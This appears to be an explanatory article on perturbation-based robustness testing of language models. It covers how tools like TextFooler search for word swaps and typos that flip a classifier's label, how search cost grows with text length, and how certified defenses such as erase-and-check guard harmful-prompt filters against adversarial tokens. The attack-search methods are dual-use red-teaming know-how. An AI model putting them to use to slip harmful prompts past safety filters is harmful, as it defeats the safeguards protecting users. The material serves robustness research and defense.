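# Limits of perturbation-based robustness testing on long texts and complex threat models

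## What perturbation-based testing is and where the two claims come from

Perturbation-based robustness testing finds inputs on which a language system fails. A tester takes a text that the system handles correctly, makes a small change that should not affect the answer, such as a typo, a synonym or a paraphrase, and checks whether it does. The change is a perturbation, and the model or application that receives the text is the system under test. Software does nearly all of this, generating the altered texts, feeding them to the system and keeping the ones that produce a wrong answer.

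Perturbation-based testing came to language from computer vision, where researchers had found that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier. Pixel values are numbers, so an image can change by an amount too small to see, but swapping even one word in a sentence is visible. Much of the work of designing a text perturbation tool is therefore choosing edits that a reader would accept as harmless.

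*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, one of the best-known tools. One of the paper's examples is a twelve-word film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." A small neural network that sorts reviews into positive and negative correctly labelled it negative. TextFooler then changed three words, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The network labelled the new version positive, though any reader would still see it as negative.

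### The four parts of a tool

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool of this kind as having four components: a goal function, a perturbation (which the paper calls a "transformation"), a set of constraints and a search method. *RITFIS* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) builds its testing framework for large language models (LLMs) from the same four. A tester can replace one component, such as the search method, without changing the others.

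The goal function defines what the tool is looking for. For the film review, that is any label other than "negative". It usually also supplies a score, so that the search can tell progress from wasted effort. Yoo and colleagues use

score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′),

where x′ is the altered text, y is the correct label and F_y is the probability that the system assigns to that label. Suppose the network gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the original review. The score is 0.05. A synonym that brings the probability down to 0.70 has not changed the answer, but it has raised the score to 0.30, and the search has a reason to keep it.

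The perturbation is the set of edits a test may make to a text. TextFooler only replaces words with synonyms. For each word, it collects up to 50 of the nearest words in a vector space built for finding synonyms, and drops any whose similarity to the original is below 0.7. Other tools insert, delete or swap characters, or translate a sentence into another language and back. RITFIS can use all of these edits, singly or in combination.

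Constraints reject edits that change the text too much. TextFooler requires the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one and the edited sentence to stay above a threshold of similarity to the original. A separate language model measures that similarity. Many tools also leave stop words ("the", "of", "is") alone, or cap the share of words that may change.

That leaves the search method, which decides what to try next. It has to be selective, because the number of possible rewrites multiplies with every extra word. TextFooler begins with word importance ranking. It deletes each word of the review in turn and records how far the probability of "negative" falls:

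I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w).

If deleting a word alone changes the label, the formula adds the gain in the new label's probability, which moves that word up the list. TextFooler then goes through the words in order of importance and tries the remaining synonyms for each. If any synonyms change the label, it picks the one of those that keeps the sentence closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that most lowers the original label's probability and moves on to the next word.

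This is a greedy search, which makes the best available edit at each step and never undoes it. Beam search keeps several partly altered versions at once, so one bad early choice does less damage. Genetic algorithms keep a population of altered texts and combine and mutate them over many rounds.

Each call to the system under test is a query. Ranking the twelve words of the film review takes thirteen queries, one for each word and one for the unaltered text, before the tool tries any synonyms. Testers often limit the number of queries per text, and the tool stops when it reaches the limit.

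### What the numbers measure

The main figure is the success rate, the share of tested inputs for which the tool finds an altered version that it counts as a failure. The success is the tool's, so a rate of 80 percent is a bad result for the system. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe their follow-up framework, AORTA, in *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing*. They drew 1,000 examples per experiment but left out of the denominator any that the system got wrong before the tool altered them. Otherwise, the rate would include errors the tool did not cause.

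The change rate is the share of words altered in a successful test case. For the film review it is three words out of twelve, or 25 percent. In tests of LLM-based software, however, the input combines a prompt, which tells the model what to do, with an example, which is the text to classify. RITFIS and its successors perturb the two as one string, so *ABFS* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a later tool from the same group, divides the number of changed words by the length of the whole string. One of the AORTA prompts for film reviews runs to about 80 words. With that prompt in front of the twelve-word review, the same three swaps give a change rate of about 3 percent. A very low change rate in this literature may therefore reflect the length of the instructions more than the subtlety of the edits, and it is not comparable with the rates that Jin and colleagues report for bare texts.

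Tests also need a rule for deciding whether the answer to an altered text is wrong, which software testers call the oracle. Nobody rereads thousands of altered reviews, so the tools assume that the correct label stays the same after the text is altered, as Yoo and colleagues state openly. An ABFS test case pairs the perturbed input with the original's label. *LEAP* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier tool from the same group that uses the label the system predicted for the original text. The two rules agree whenever that prediction was correct. Both can misjudge an answer if a synonym changes the text's meaning, because the correct label may change too.

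Everything described so far relies on the system's probability or confidence score, which shows when an edit has helped a little. Researchers call this soft-label testing. Hard-label testing uses only the system's final answer. An edit that lowers the confidence in "negative" from 0.95 to 0.51 then gives the same result as an edit that does nothing, and words can't be ranked by how much the score drops. Hard-label testing is harder, but it is closer to the position of an outsider who sends text to a company's product and gets back only a decision.

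LLMs blur this distinction. A conventional classifier normally computes a probability for every label. RITFIS and AORTA instead prompt the model to write a label and a confidence figure, to three decimal places in AORTA's case. That figure is generated text and may not reflect how close the model is to changing its answer. A search guided by an unreliable figure will sometimes make poor choices, whatever the length of the text. Xiao and colleagues themselves attribute some of AORTA's weaker results on particular models to unstable or incorrect confidence outputs.

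### The RITFIS sentence and its two readings

Xiao and colleagues, a group centred on Hohai University in Nanjing, released RITFIS in February 2024. They adapted 17 testing methods that other researchers had designed for earlier neural networks to LLM-based software, and ran five in full, including TextFooler. In the abstract, they concluded that existing methods have "limitations, especially when dealing with lengthy texts and structurally complex threat models".

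The first claim, about length, is based on lower success rates on the dataset with the longest texts. The second is harder to state precisely because of what the group means by "threat model".

The group uses "threat model" to mean the model being tested. The RITFIS experiments "used Llama-2-70b as the threat model"; Llama-2-70b is an open LLM from Meta with 70 billion parameters. In the 2023 LEAP paper, the group had called the tested network the "victim model", a common term in this field. They switched to "threat model" from RITFIS onwards, and the ABFS paper makes the meaning explicit: "the LLM under test (i.e., the threat model)".

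Security researchers use "threat model" differently. Ye, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Hidden Risks of LLMs*, trace the phrase to computer security, where it refers to identifying, evaluating and managing the threats a system may face. In work on attacks, it has come to mean a statement of what the adversary knows and what they can change, where and how often. Jin and colleagues include a short section with that title in their TextFooler paper. Their attacker does not know the network's architecture, parameters or training data, and can only submit texts and read the predictions and confidence scores. The RITFIS experiments later used TextFooler to attack a "threat model" in the other sense, the model being tested.

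In the group's own usage, the claim is that the tools struggle when the system under test is structurally complex. The group doesn't specify whether structure means the size of the network or the software around it, though Xiao and colleagues do suggest that the "complexity and high integration" of LLM-based software may hide flaws from standard tests. Their evidence for this claim is thin, because they tested one model, called it directly, and compared one tool's success rate with its published figure on older networks.

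A reader with a security background will take the same words to mean that the tools perform poorly when the permitted changes are complex. For the film review, a simple threat model would allow only synonym swaps in the review. A compositional one might allow typos in the review, a reworded instruction in the prompt and an added sentence in a document the application looks up, all at once or over several turns of a conversation.

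Both readings need examining, because evidence for one does not automatically carry over to the other. A tester can try simple synonym swaps on a very large model, or a combined attack on a small classifier. In deployed products, though, the two kinds of complexity tend to occur together. An assistant that reads email, searches the web and calls other programs is a more complex system than a bare model, and a perturbation can enter through each of those channels. Below, "threat model" has only its security meaning, and "system under test" refers to what the RITFIS paper calls the threat model.

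### How long is "lengthy"?

The RITFIS experiments used three datasets of fairly short texts. The shortest are in MR, which contains one-line summaries of film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes and averages 20 words per text by Jin and colleagues' count. Financial Phrasebank contains sentences from English-language news about companies listed in Helsinki, and averages 24.87 words according to the AORTA paper. The longest texts are in AG's News, where each item is a headline and a short description. They average 47.26 words in the AORTA paper and 43 in Jin and colleagues' count, probably because of different samples or different ways of splitting text into words.

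The texts described as "lengthy" in the claim are news blurbs of fewer than 50 words. The AORTA prompt's instructions alone are longer than the average text in any of the three datasets. Earlier work by Jin and colleagues included a set of full news articles that average 885 words.

Models can now process much longer texts. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a context window, the most text a model can take into account at once, of 1 million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 models and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, and 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, by the rule of thumb in AI Central's *The Context Window*, so a million tokens is around 750,000 words, or nearly 16,000 average AG's News items. Most inputs are much shorter than this limit, but a contract, a code repository or a long support conversation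 is still hundreds or thousands of times longer than anything in the RITFIS datasets. We can't tell from the RITFIS data whether a pattern across texts of 20 to 47 words continues at those lengths.

### Three ways a test can go wrong

"Limitations" is a loose word, and it covers at least three different problems.

A test can be too slow or too expensive to use, because every query takes time and queries to a commercial model also cost money. A search that would certainly find the failure after a month of queries is of little use to a team that must release its model within days. Xiao and colleagues left genetic algorithms and another family of population-based methods out of their main AORTA comparison because of their running time, without disputing that they can find failures.

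A test can also miss failures that exist. Suppose TextFooler had tried its word swaps on the film review and the label had stayed "negative". The network might be robust on that review. But the greedy search may have kept a poor first swap, the query limit may have stopped it too early, or the network may have been vulnerable to a typo when the tool tried only synonyms. The tool records the same result in every case, so a report that counts it as a pass can make the system look safer than it is.

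The opposite error is to report a failure that is not real. The ABFS paper opens with a news item about rising stock markets, "boosting investor optimism". Changing "boosting" to "dampening" flips the model's label from positive to negative, which Xiao and colleagues present as a misclassification. But the substitution changes the sentence's meaning and makes the news worse, so the negative label seems reasonable. The fault lies with the oracle, which still counts the original label as correct.

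Reducing one of these problems can make another worse. Tighter constraints remove false failures but also some real ones. As Yoo and colleagues point out, looser constraints raise the success rate by giving the search more candidates, which is easy to mistake for a better search method. A fall in the success rate on longer texts is just as ambiguous. The tool may be missing failures, the search may have reached its query limit sooner, or the system may be harder to fool when it has more words to go on.

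## The theory of how the search grows with length and combined changes

### Counting the rewrites

The number of ways to rewrite a text grows exponentially with its length. Suppose a text has W words and each word has T acceptable substitutes. Every word then has T + 1 options, because it can also stay as it is. The choices are independent, so the options multiply and give (T + 1)^W versions of the text. One of those is the original, which leaves the figure that Yoo and colleagues use for the number of perturbed texts:

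(T + 1)^W − 1.

With ten substitutes per word, each extra word multiplies the number of altered versions by eleven. The twelve-word film review has about 3.1 trillion versions, and a text of 40 words, slightly shorter than the average AG's News item, has about 4.5 × 10^41. For a 20,000-word report, the number of versions has 20,828 digits.

Most of those versions change so many words that no reader would accept them as the same text, so a tester can shrink the search space by limiting the number of changes. If at most three words may change, the 40-word text has just under 10 million altered versions and the 20,000-word text has about 1.3 quadrillion. The number still rises steeply, roughly with the cube of the length, but no longer exponentially. Many tools instead cap the share of words that may change. A cap of 10 percent allows four changes in the shorter text and 2,000 in the longer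 one, so the number of versions again grows exponentially with length.

### What a search costs

No tester can run a system on 10^41 texts, so a practical search has to be selective. Greedy search tries every substitute for every word, keeps the best change and starts again. One round takes up to W·T queries. There can be W rounds, since each word changes at most once, so the number of queries grows as W²·T. Beam search does the same for b partly altered texts at once, where b is the width of the beam. Word importance ranking reduces the query count of greedy search by a factor of W because it fixes the order of the words at the start. It uses W queries to rank them and then at most T for each word.

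The genetic algorithm that Yoo and colleagues tested keeps a population of p texts. In each of g generations, it makes one new change to each text, at a randomly chosen word. Particle swarm optimization also keeps a population, but it generates substitutes for all the words of each text and moves the texts towards the best versions found so far.

The table applies the paper's search complexity formulas to T = 10, a beam width of 8, a population of 60 and 20 generations. The last three values come from its experiments.

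| Search method | Growth in queries | 40 words | 20,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with word importance ranking | W·T, plus W for the ranking | 440 | 220,000 |
| Plain greedy | W²·T | 16,000 | 4 billion |
| Beam search | b·W²·T | 128,000 | 32 billion |
| Genetic algorithm | g·p·T | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm optimization | g·p·W·T | 480,000 | 240 million |

The formulas give orders of growth, so they ignore constant factors. Plain greedy search, for example, needs about half the figure shown because later rounds skip words that have already changed. Yoo and colleagues report measured counts well below these upper bounds, but the counts grow with length in the same way.

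The genetic algorithm's query count does not grow with the length of the text, since W does not appear in its formula, but the search covers a smaller share of a longer text. At ten queries per word, 12,000 queries cover only about 1,200 choices of word. In a 20,000-word text, the search would leave more than 90 percent of the words untouched. The main risk for long texts is therefore missing a failure rather than exceeding the query budget.

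Each query also gets longer as the text does, because the system has to read the whole text every time. A ranked search makes up to W(T + 1) queries of about W words each, so the system reads up to about W²(T + 1) words. For the 40-word text, that is at most 440 queries and 17,600 words. For the 20,000-word text, which is 500 times longer, it is at most 220,000 queries and 4.4 billion words, or 250,000 times as many words. The number of queries grows linearly with the length of the text, but the number of words read grows quadratically, and so does the price of testing a commercial model that is billed by the token.

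For LLM-based software, W includes the prompt whenever the testing tool perturbs it, as ABFS by Xiao and colleagues does. Adding an 80-word prompt before the film review raises W from 12 to 92. A ranked search then takes at most 1,012 queries instead of 132, and the model processes at most about 93,000 words instead of about 1,600.

All of these figures are upper bounds, because a search stops at its first success, many words have fewer than ten usable synonyms, and the constraints discard some candidates before they reach the system. A fragile system may fail after a handful of swaps. The search runs to the end only on texts where it finds no successful change, so a robust system takes the most queries to test, and a query limit is most likely to cut its search short.

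In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) set such a limit when they attacked several text classifiers, allowing 3,000 queries and two hours per text. With ten substitutes per word, 3,000 queries would cover a complete ranked search of 272 words, about the average length of the longest texts in their study. On a 20,000-word text, the attack would reach the limit during the ranking, before trying any synonyms. Huang and colleagues counted a text as robust if the attack reached either limit. That is reasonable when most searches finish, but on much longer texts it would count unfinished searches as passes.

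Better search methods can find more failures within a given computing budget. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *BASFuzz* that a beam of fixed width sometimes wastes computation and sometimes drops a path that would have led to a failure. Their tool widens the beam when the candidates are varied and narrows it when they are similar. It also occasionally accepts a slightly worse text to escape a dead end, but neither change makes the search space smaller.

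### Combining kinds of change

The search grows with the length of the text and also with the number of perturbations combined. A tool with ten types of perturbation, such as typos, synonyms and paraphrases, needs ten types of test if each is applied alone. Applying two different types in sequence gives 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, and applying three gives 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered triples. The order matters because each change alters the text that the next one acts on. For instance, a typo can prevent a word from matching an entry in a synonym list, and translating the text into another language and back can correct the typo. Each triple is also a search space of its own, since a change such as a typo can go in many places.

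The formula for words also applies to parts of a prompt. Suppose a prompt has five components, such as a role, an instruction, a worked example, an answer format and a closing reminder, and each has ten alternative wordings. Changing one component at a time takes 50 tests. Changing them in every combination gives 11^5 − 1 = 161,050 variants. A full ranked search of a 40-word text under the original prompt and each variant would take up to about 71 million queries.

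The number of those combinations a tester needs to try depends on interaction, the part of a combined effect that the separate effects do not predict. With no interaction, the 50 single tests would predict all the rest. If only pairs of components interact, the tester can use pairwise testing, a standard method from software engineering. It needs only 121 well-chosen prompts to include every pairing of two settings from different components, but it could still miss a failure that needs three particular settings at once. Only experiments can show how often real perturbations interact.

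An adversary who can enter text in several places creates the same kind of growth. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) counts the possible attacks on a prompt of n tokens. If the adversary can append a block of up to l tokens from a vocabulary of V, the number of attacks grows as V^l. Allowing the block anywhere in the prompt multiplies that by n. With k separate blocks, the count grows as (n·V^l)^k. Because n is in the base and k is in the exponent, adding one more block enlarges the space far more than doubling the prompt's length.

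### Why size alone does not defeat a search

A large search space does not by itself make a test on a long text fail, because the test needs to find only one altered version that changes the system's answer. If 1 percent of the versions change it, a tester who picks versions at random will need 100 tries on average, whether there are 161,050 versions or 10^41. The difficulty depends on the share of versions that change the answer and on how well the score guides the search towards them.

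A longer text also has more places to find a failure. Suppose each word independently has a 2 percent chance of being a weak spot, where replacing that word alone can change the answer. A 40-word text then has a 55 percent chance of containing at least one weak spot, and a 400-word text has a chance above 99.9 percent.

The weakness in this argument is that it fixes the chance per word at 2 percent. In a long review, many words usually point to the same verdict, so replacing one removes less of the evidence. If the chance per word falls in proportion to length, to 0.2 percent at 400 words, the longer text is back at 55 percent. If it falls faster, long texts are harder to break than short ones, and if it falls more slowly, they are easier. The counting formula doesn't determine how fast the chance falls, and the rate probably varies between tasks.

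Dilution affects the search as well as the system. Deleting one word out of 20,000 may barely change the probability of the label, so ranking words by this change may be little better than ordering them at random. The problem is worse in LLM-based tests where the model writes its confidence to three decimal places, as in AORTA, because a change much smaller than 0.001 may not show at all. The 20,000 ranking queries would then give the tool almost no information.

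Greedy search can still do well in an enormous space if the score it tries to raise is submodular, meaning that each swap adds less once others are in place. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, may be approximately submodular. If the score also never falls as changes accumulate, a classical theorem guarantees greedy search at least half of the largest gain possible with the same number of changes. However, half of the largest gain in score may not be enough to change the model's answer.

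Changes that work only in combination do not show diminishing returns. Suppose a typo and a reworded instruction each have no effect alone but together make the system fail. Because neither change produces a gain by itself, a greedy search has no basis for choosing either. A search can miss such a failure even among a few thousand combinations, yet it may find a failure almost immediately in a long text with many weak spots.

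### Certificates that check every erasure

Some researchers have replaced the search with a proof, called a certificate, that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the answer. The limit, such as three changed words, is called the certified radius. Unlike an unsuccessful search, a valid certificate rules out any failure within that radius.

Kumar and colleagues built a certificate for filters that detect harmful prompts. Their adversary adds up to d tokens to a harmful prompt to get it past the filter. Their defence, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from the prompt it receives and runs the filter on every resulting version. If the adversary added no more than d tokens, one of those versions must be the original harmful prompt. If the filter recognises the original, the defence will therefore catch the altered prompt, whichever tokens were added. With DistilBERT, a small language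 model, as the filter, the defence had a certified accuracy of 100 percent on 120 harmful prompts.

The number of checks depends on where the adversary can add tokens. If the tokens can only go at the end, d checks are enough. A single block anywhere in the prompt needs about n·d checks, and k blocks need about (n·d)^k. Scattered tokens need a check for every set of up to d positions, which grows as n^d. If each word is one token and d = 2, a 40-word text has 820 erased versions (40 + 780), and a 1,000-word text has 500,500 (1,000 + 499,500). With d = 3, the longer text has about 167 million.

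Kumar and colleagues report timings for safe prompts averaging about 14 tokens. With DistilBERT, checking a prompt took 0.32 seconds when up to two scattered tokens were erased, 4.59 seconds with up to four and 28.11 seconds with up to six. A 14-token prompt has 105 versions with one or two tokens erased. At the same speed per version, checking the 500,500 such versions of a 1,000-word text would take about 25 minutes, without allowing for the greater length of each one.

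More checks also mean more false alarms, because the defence rejects a prompt if the filter flags any version of it. If a filter wrongly and independently flagged one harmless version in a thousand, the defence would reject 56 percent of harmless 40-word prompts at d = 2 and practically every harmless 1,000-word prompt. Real errors are not independent, and training helps. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on erased versions of safe prompts, and it accepted 99.2 percent of safe prompts with up to six tokens erased. Accuracy fell faster with Llama 2, which had no such training.

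### Certificates from random deletion

Randomized smoothing avoids checking every version of a text. It makes many copies, hides or deletes a random selection of words in each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. If an adversary has changed only a few words, most copies will be missing those words, and the classifier will receive the same input as it would have without the attack.

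Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, build on a standard formula for this. Suppose each copy keeps s of the n words and the adversary changes d of them. The probability that a copy keeps none of the changed words is C(n − d, s)/C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The share of copies that vote for a label can therefore shift by at most

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s).

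With two possible labels, the answer is safe if the winning label's share is above 0.5 + Δ. In practice, the tester estimates this share from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound.

If each copy of a 40-word text keeps four words, the chance Δ that a copy includes at least one of two changed words is 0.19, so the winning label needs more than 69 percent of the votes. Keeping 100 words of a 1,000-word text gives the same Δ, so the greater length does not weaken the certificate. If only 20 of the 1,000 words are kept, Δ is about 0.18 for ten changed words, and the certificate covers five times as many changes. This works only if the classifier can get the answer right from 20 words.

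Huang and colleagues use this effect in AdaptDel, which deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts. The certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions. AdaptDel runs the classifier 5,000 times per text, whatever the length, with 1,000 runs to choose the answer and 4,000 to certify it. At a baseline deletion rate of 90 percent, the average certified radius was about 1 edit for Yelp reviews, 2.9 for IMDB film reviews, 5.7 for news articles and 6.3 for emails in a spam-detection dataset. A version with tuned deletion rates reached 12.4 edits on the emails.

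Length does not explain all of these differences. The film reviews average 231 words and the emails 228, yet the radius for the emails is more than twice as large. Spam probably contains telltale words in many places, so a small sample of words is enough to identify it, while the classification of a film review can depend on a few phrases. The loss of accuracy fits this explanation. Smoothing reduced accuracy on the emails only from 98.0 to 97.7 percent. On Yelp, where the classifier has to choose between five ratings, accuracy fell from 69.3 to 57.0 percent.

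For the emails, the median certificate covered more than 10^38 altered texts, too many for any search to try. Huang and colleagues ruled them all out, at a stated level of confidence, with 5,000 runs. The number of possible texts doesn't by itself determine whether a proof can succeed, and the same is true of a search.

### Certificates for large language models

Researchers have extended smoothing to LLMs, where every run takes more computation. Wang and colleagues certified GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model available only through queries, using 1,000 altered copies of each input. The average radius was 1.16 words on school mathematics problems, 1.58 on sentences from film reviews and 3.51 on AG's News. These radii apply to the input after a language model has removed the less important words. The method also fills hidden positions with similar words, and the proof depends on the filling being the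 same for the original and the attacked text. This condition can fail if the method picks a synonym of the word the adversary has changed, so the radii are less reliable than those from plain deletion.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes the same trade-off for harmful prompts: keeping fewer tokens gives a stronger guarantee but makes the prompt harder to classify correctly. The method therefore uses a validation set to find the settings that best balance the two. A stricter standard of proof also requires more computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports using a million samples for each of 50 prompts per configuration, and the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end H800 processors.

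Certifying some older networks takes much less computation. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) calculates a limit on how far one insertion, deletion or substitution can move a classifier's output. The method certifies a text in a single run, about 10,000 times faster than earlier approaches, but it works only for convolutional networks and its guarantees cover only a few edits. On AG's News, it verified 38.80 percent of texts as correct and safe against one edit and 13.93 percent against two.

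A smoothing certificate covers only the voting procedure, so a company that deploys the model without the vote gets no guarantee. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) add in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that smoothing inherits the model's average performance on perturbed inputs, so a model that handles such inputs badly will still do so after smoothing. They note that these methods mostly suit classification, which excludes much of what people use LLMs for.

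Counting edits also describes many compositional threat models poorly. A radius of ten words covers any mixture of small edits in any positions, which a search cannot guarantee. But rewording an 80-word instruction may change most of its words and fall far outside the radius, even though the meaning is the same. Even a radius of one word includes the change from "boosting" to "dampening", which should change the answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

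A weaker guarantee can cover any kind of change that a tester knows how to generate. *Lumos* (2025) describes certification by sampling, in which the tester draws random prompts from a defined distribution, counts how often the system behaves as it should, and calculates a confidence interval for the true rate. If none of 300 random variants fails, the tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all variants would fail. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how long the texts are or how many types of change the distribution combines.

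Zhou and colleagues derive a related guarantee from inside the model. For random changes to n input components, they limit the movement of an internal output to

ε = C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ)).

Here C is a bound on the average shift that the changes cause, c is the largest change to any one component, and γ measures the output's sensitivity. The bound holds for all m texts at once with probability 1 − φ. The second term grows with the square root of n, so 25 times as many components make it five times larger. Zhou and colleagues also reduce C directly by subtracting a correction from the output.

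Random changes are much easier to cover than chosen ones, because random changes partly cancel out, while an adversary can choose changes that don't. If one variant in a million makes the system fail, a tester who samples 300 at random will still estimate the failure rate accurately, but will almost certainly miss the one variant an adversary needs.

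## Experiments on short and long texts with earlier classifiers

Researchers measured how text length affects perturbation-based robustness testing tools well before applying them to LLMs. They tested small classifiers, which cost almost nothing to query thousands of times, and commercial text services, which limited free use.

### Commercial text services

In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) used a tool of the same name to attack ten sentiment-analysis systems, including services from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. The tool relied only on the labels and confidence scores that the systems returned.

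TextBugger saves queries on long texts by ranking sentences before words. It submits each sentence to the classifier on its own, drops any that get a different label from the whole text, and starts with the sentence classified with the highest confidence. Within that sentence, it ranks the words by deletion and tries five edits on each: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a lookalike such as "0" for "o", and replacing the word with one of similar meaning. It keeps the most effective edit and moves on to the next sentence only if the label has not changed. A long review with one decisive sentence may therefore take little more work to attack than a short one.

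To measure the effect of length, Li and colleagues used TextBugger to attack texts of up to 200 words on Google Cloud NLP, IBM Watson and Microsoft Azure. Length had little effect on the success rate. The time per text rose with length on the Google and Microsoft services. On IBM Watson, it rose up to about 60 words and then fluctuated, because beyond that length TextBugger altered hardly any more text. The attack took no more than about 100 seconds per text on any service.

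The paper nevertheless calls the attack on long documents "a bit weaker", referring to its effect on confidence. If a service gives a review a 0.9 probability of being negative and the altered version 0.2, the shift is 0.7. On the Google and IBM services, this shift was smaller for longer texts. The label changed about as often, but the services assigned the wrong label with less confidence, probably because the sentences that TextBugger left unchanged still supported the original label.

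The same paper compares full film reviews from IMDB, which average 216 words, with MR sentences, which average 32 by its count. Across the ten systems, TextBugger took 1.4 to 6.4 times as long on IMDB, which is less than the nearly sevenfold difference in text length. Its success rate was higher on IMDB for six systems and lower for four.

An older tool, DeepWordBug, did worse on the long reviews for seven of the ten systems. On TheySay, its success rate was 56.3 percent on MR and 9.5 percent on IMDB, while TextBugger's was 90.2 percent on MR and 94.3 percent on IMDB. A tester using only DeepWordBug would have wrongly concluded that TheySay handled long reviews well, because the tool missed most of the failures. Li and colleagues attribute DeepWordBug's weaker results partly to the fact that it chooses edits at random, whereas TextBugger compares five edits and keeps the best.

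### A benchmark with a fixed search space

TextBugger and DeepWordBug differ in both the edits they make and the way they search. Yoo and colleagues separated the two by running every search method on the same sets of permitted edits. They defined three such search spaces, each with a different source of synonyms:

- a vector space of the kind that TextFooler uses;
- HowNet, a database that breaks Chinese and English words down into basic units of meaning;
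- WordNet, a lexical database of English.

In all three, a substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered text had to score at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original.

The experiments tested BERT, a small language model from Google, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. The inputs were 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 MR sentences and 1,000 items from SNLI, a dataset in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. Yelp reviews average about 152 words and MR sentences about 20. The main comparison had no query limit. The table gives the BERT results for three of the search methods.

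| Search method | Synonym source | Success on Yelp | Success on MR | Queries on Yelp | Queries on MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word importance ranking (deletion) | Vector space | 33.7% | 17.0% | 189 | 29 |
| | HowNet | 91.9% | 53.6% | 364 | 59 |
| | WordNet | 54.3% | 54.0% | 238 | 40 |
| Beam search (width 8) | Vector space | 42.7% | 21.8% | 5,546 | 175 |
| | HowNet | 95.6% | 81.2% | 19,810 | 632 |
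| | WordNet | 67.3% | 65.8% | 9,674 | 303 |
| Particle swarm optimization | Vector space | 47.2% | 21.8% | 20,279 | 2,413 |
| | HowNet | 96.6% | 82.4% | 62,346 | 2,039 |
| | WordNet | 74.9% | 65.4% | 28,971 | 2,078 |

Word importance ranking, beam search and particle swarm optimization all needed more queries on longer texts but succeeded at least as often. Yelp texts were between seven and eight times as long as MR texts. On Yelp, word importance ranking needed about six times as many queries, beam search more than 30 times as many, and particle swarm optimization between 8 and 31 times as many. The success rate was higher on Yelp in 57 of 60 comparisons, which covered both models, all three search spaces and all ten search variants in the benchmark.

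The query counts understate the cost of a full test, because they leave out the unsuccessful searches, which run to the end.

Word importance ranking, the less computationally demanding search, also missed failures. With WordNet synonyms, it succeeded on 54.3 percent of Yelp reviews, while particle swarm optimization succeeded on 74.9 percent. At least a fifth of the reviews had a failure that the ranked search did not find. On MR the gap was 11 percentage points. But the gap was not always wider on longer texts. With HowNet synonyms, it was 29 points on MR and only 5 on Yelp.

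Yoo and colleagues also tested whether the ranking was worth the extra queries by trying the words in random order. With WordNet synonyms, random order succeeded on 53.9 percent of Yelp reviews, almost the same as ranking by deletion, and used half as many queries. With HowNet synonyms, it succeeded on only 72.3 percent, against 91.9 percent for the ranked search. At this length, deleting single words still provided useful information, but not always.

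The paper recommends beam search for inputs of a sentence or two. For texts longer than a few sentences, it recommends word importance ranking as the most practical choice, and beam search or particle swarm optimization if the amount of computation doesn't matter. Tools for long texts therefore tend to use word importance ranking, which misses more adversarial examples.

### Are long texts harder to break?

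Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm*, write that "long sentences are easy to attack" because they contain more words to replace and more combinations of synonyms. Their tool therefore ranks the words of a short text and runs an enhanced beam search, but on a long text it skips the ranking and tries an ordinary beam search first. Against BERT, it succeeded on 100 percent of IMDB reviews and 91.6 percent of items from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences averaging 17 words. It used 1,313 queries per text on IMDB and 403 on SST-2.

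In other experiments, attacks succeeded less often on longer texts. In *TextHacker*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran particle swarm optimization against BERT and found a success rate of 74.4 percent on the short texts of MR, 60.3 percent on IMDB and 47.9 percent on Yelp. The same search method did better on Yelp than on MR in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues.

The main difference is probably the query limit. Yu and colleagues allowed 2,000 queries per text, whereas successful particle swarm searches on Yelp took at least 20,000 on average in the benchmark without a query limit. An experiment on IMDB with the same 2,000-query limit supports this explanation. A genetic algorithm succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with a population of 30 texts and 88.2 percent with a population of four, although the smaller population changed a larger share of the words. The larger population used too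 many queries in each round. Both runs tested BERT on the same dataset, so the low figure reflected the search settings, not the model's robustness.

The limit on how many words may be changed also affects how robust a classifier appears. Yu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues count a test case as a success only if it changes no more than about a quarter of the words, which allows 5 changes in a 20-word sentence and 53 in a 215-word review. Longer texts need more changes, but the number grows more slowly than the length. *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) reports that TextFooler changed an average of 4.2 words to make BERT fail on MR and 18.7 words on IMDB, where the texts are almost 11 times as long. The share of words changed therefore falls from about 21 percent to 9 percent. A limit of ten words per text would make classifiers look robust on long reviews, and a limit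 of 10 percent of the words would do the same for short sentences.

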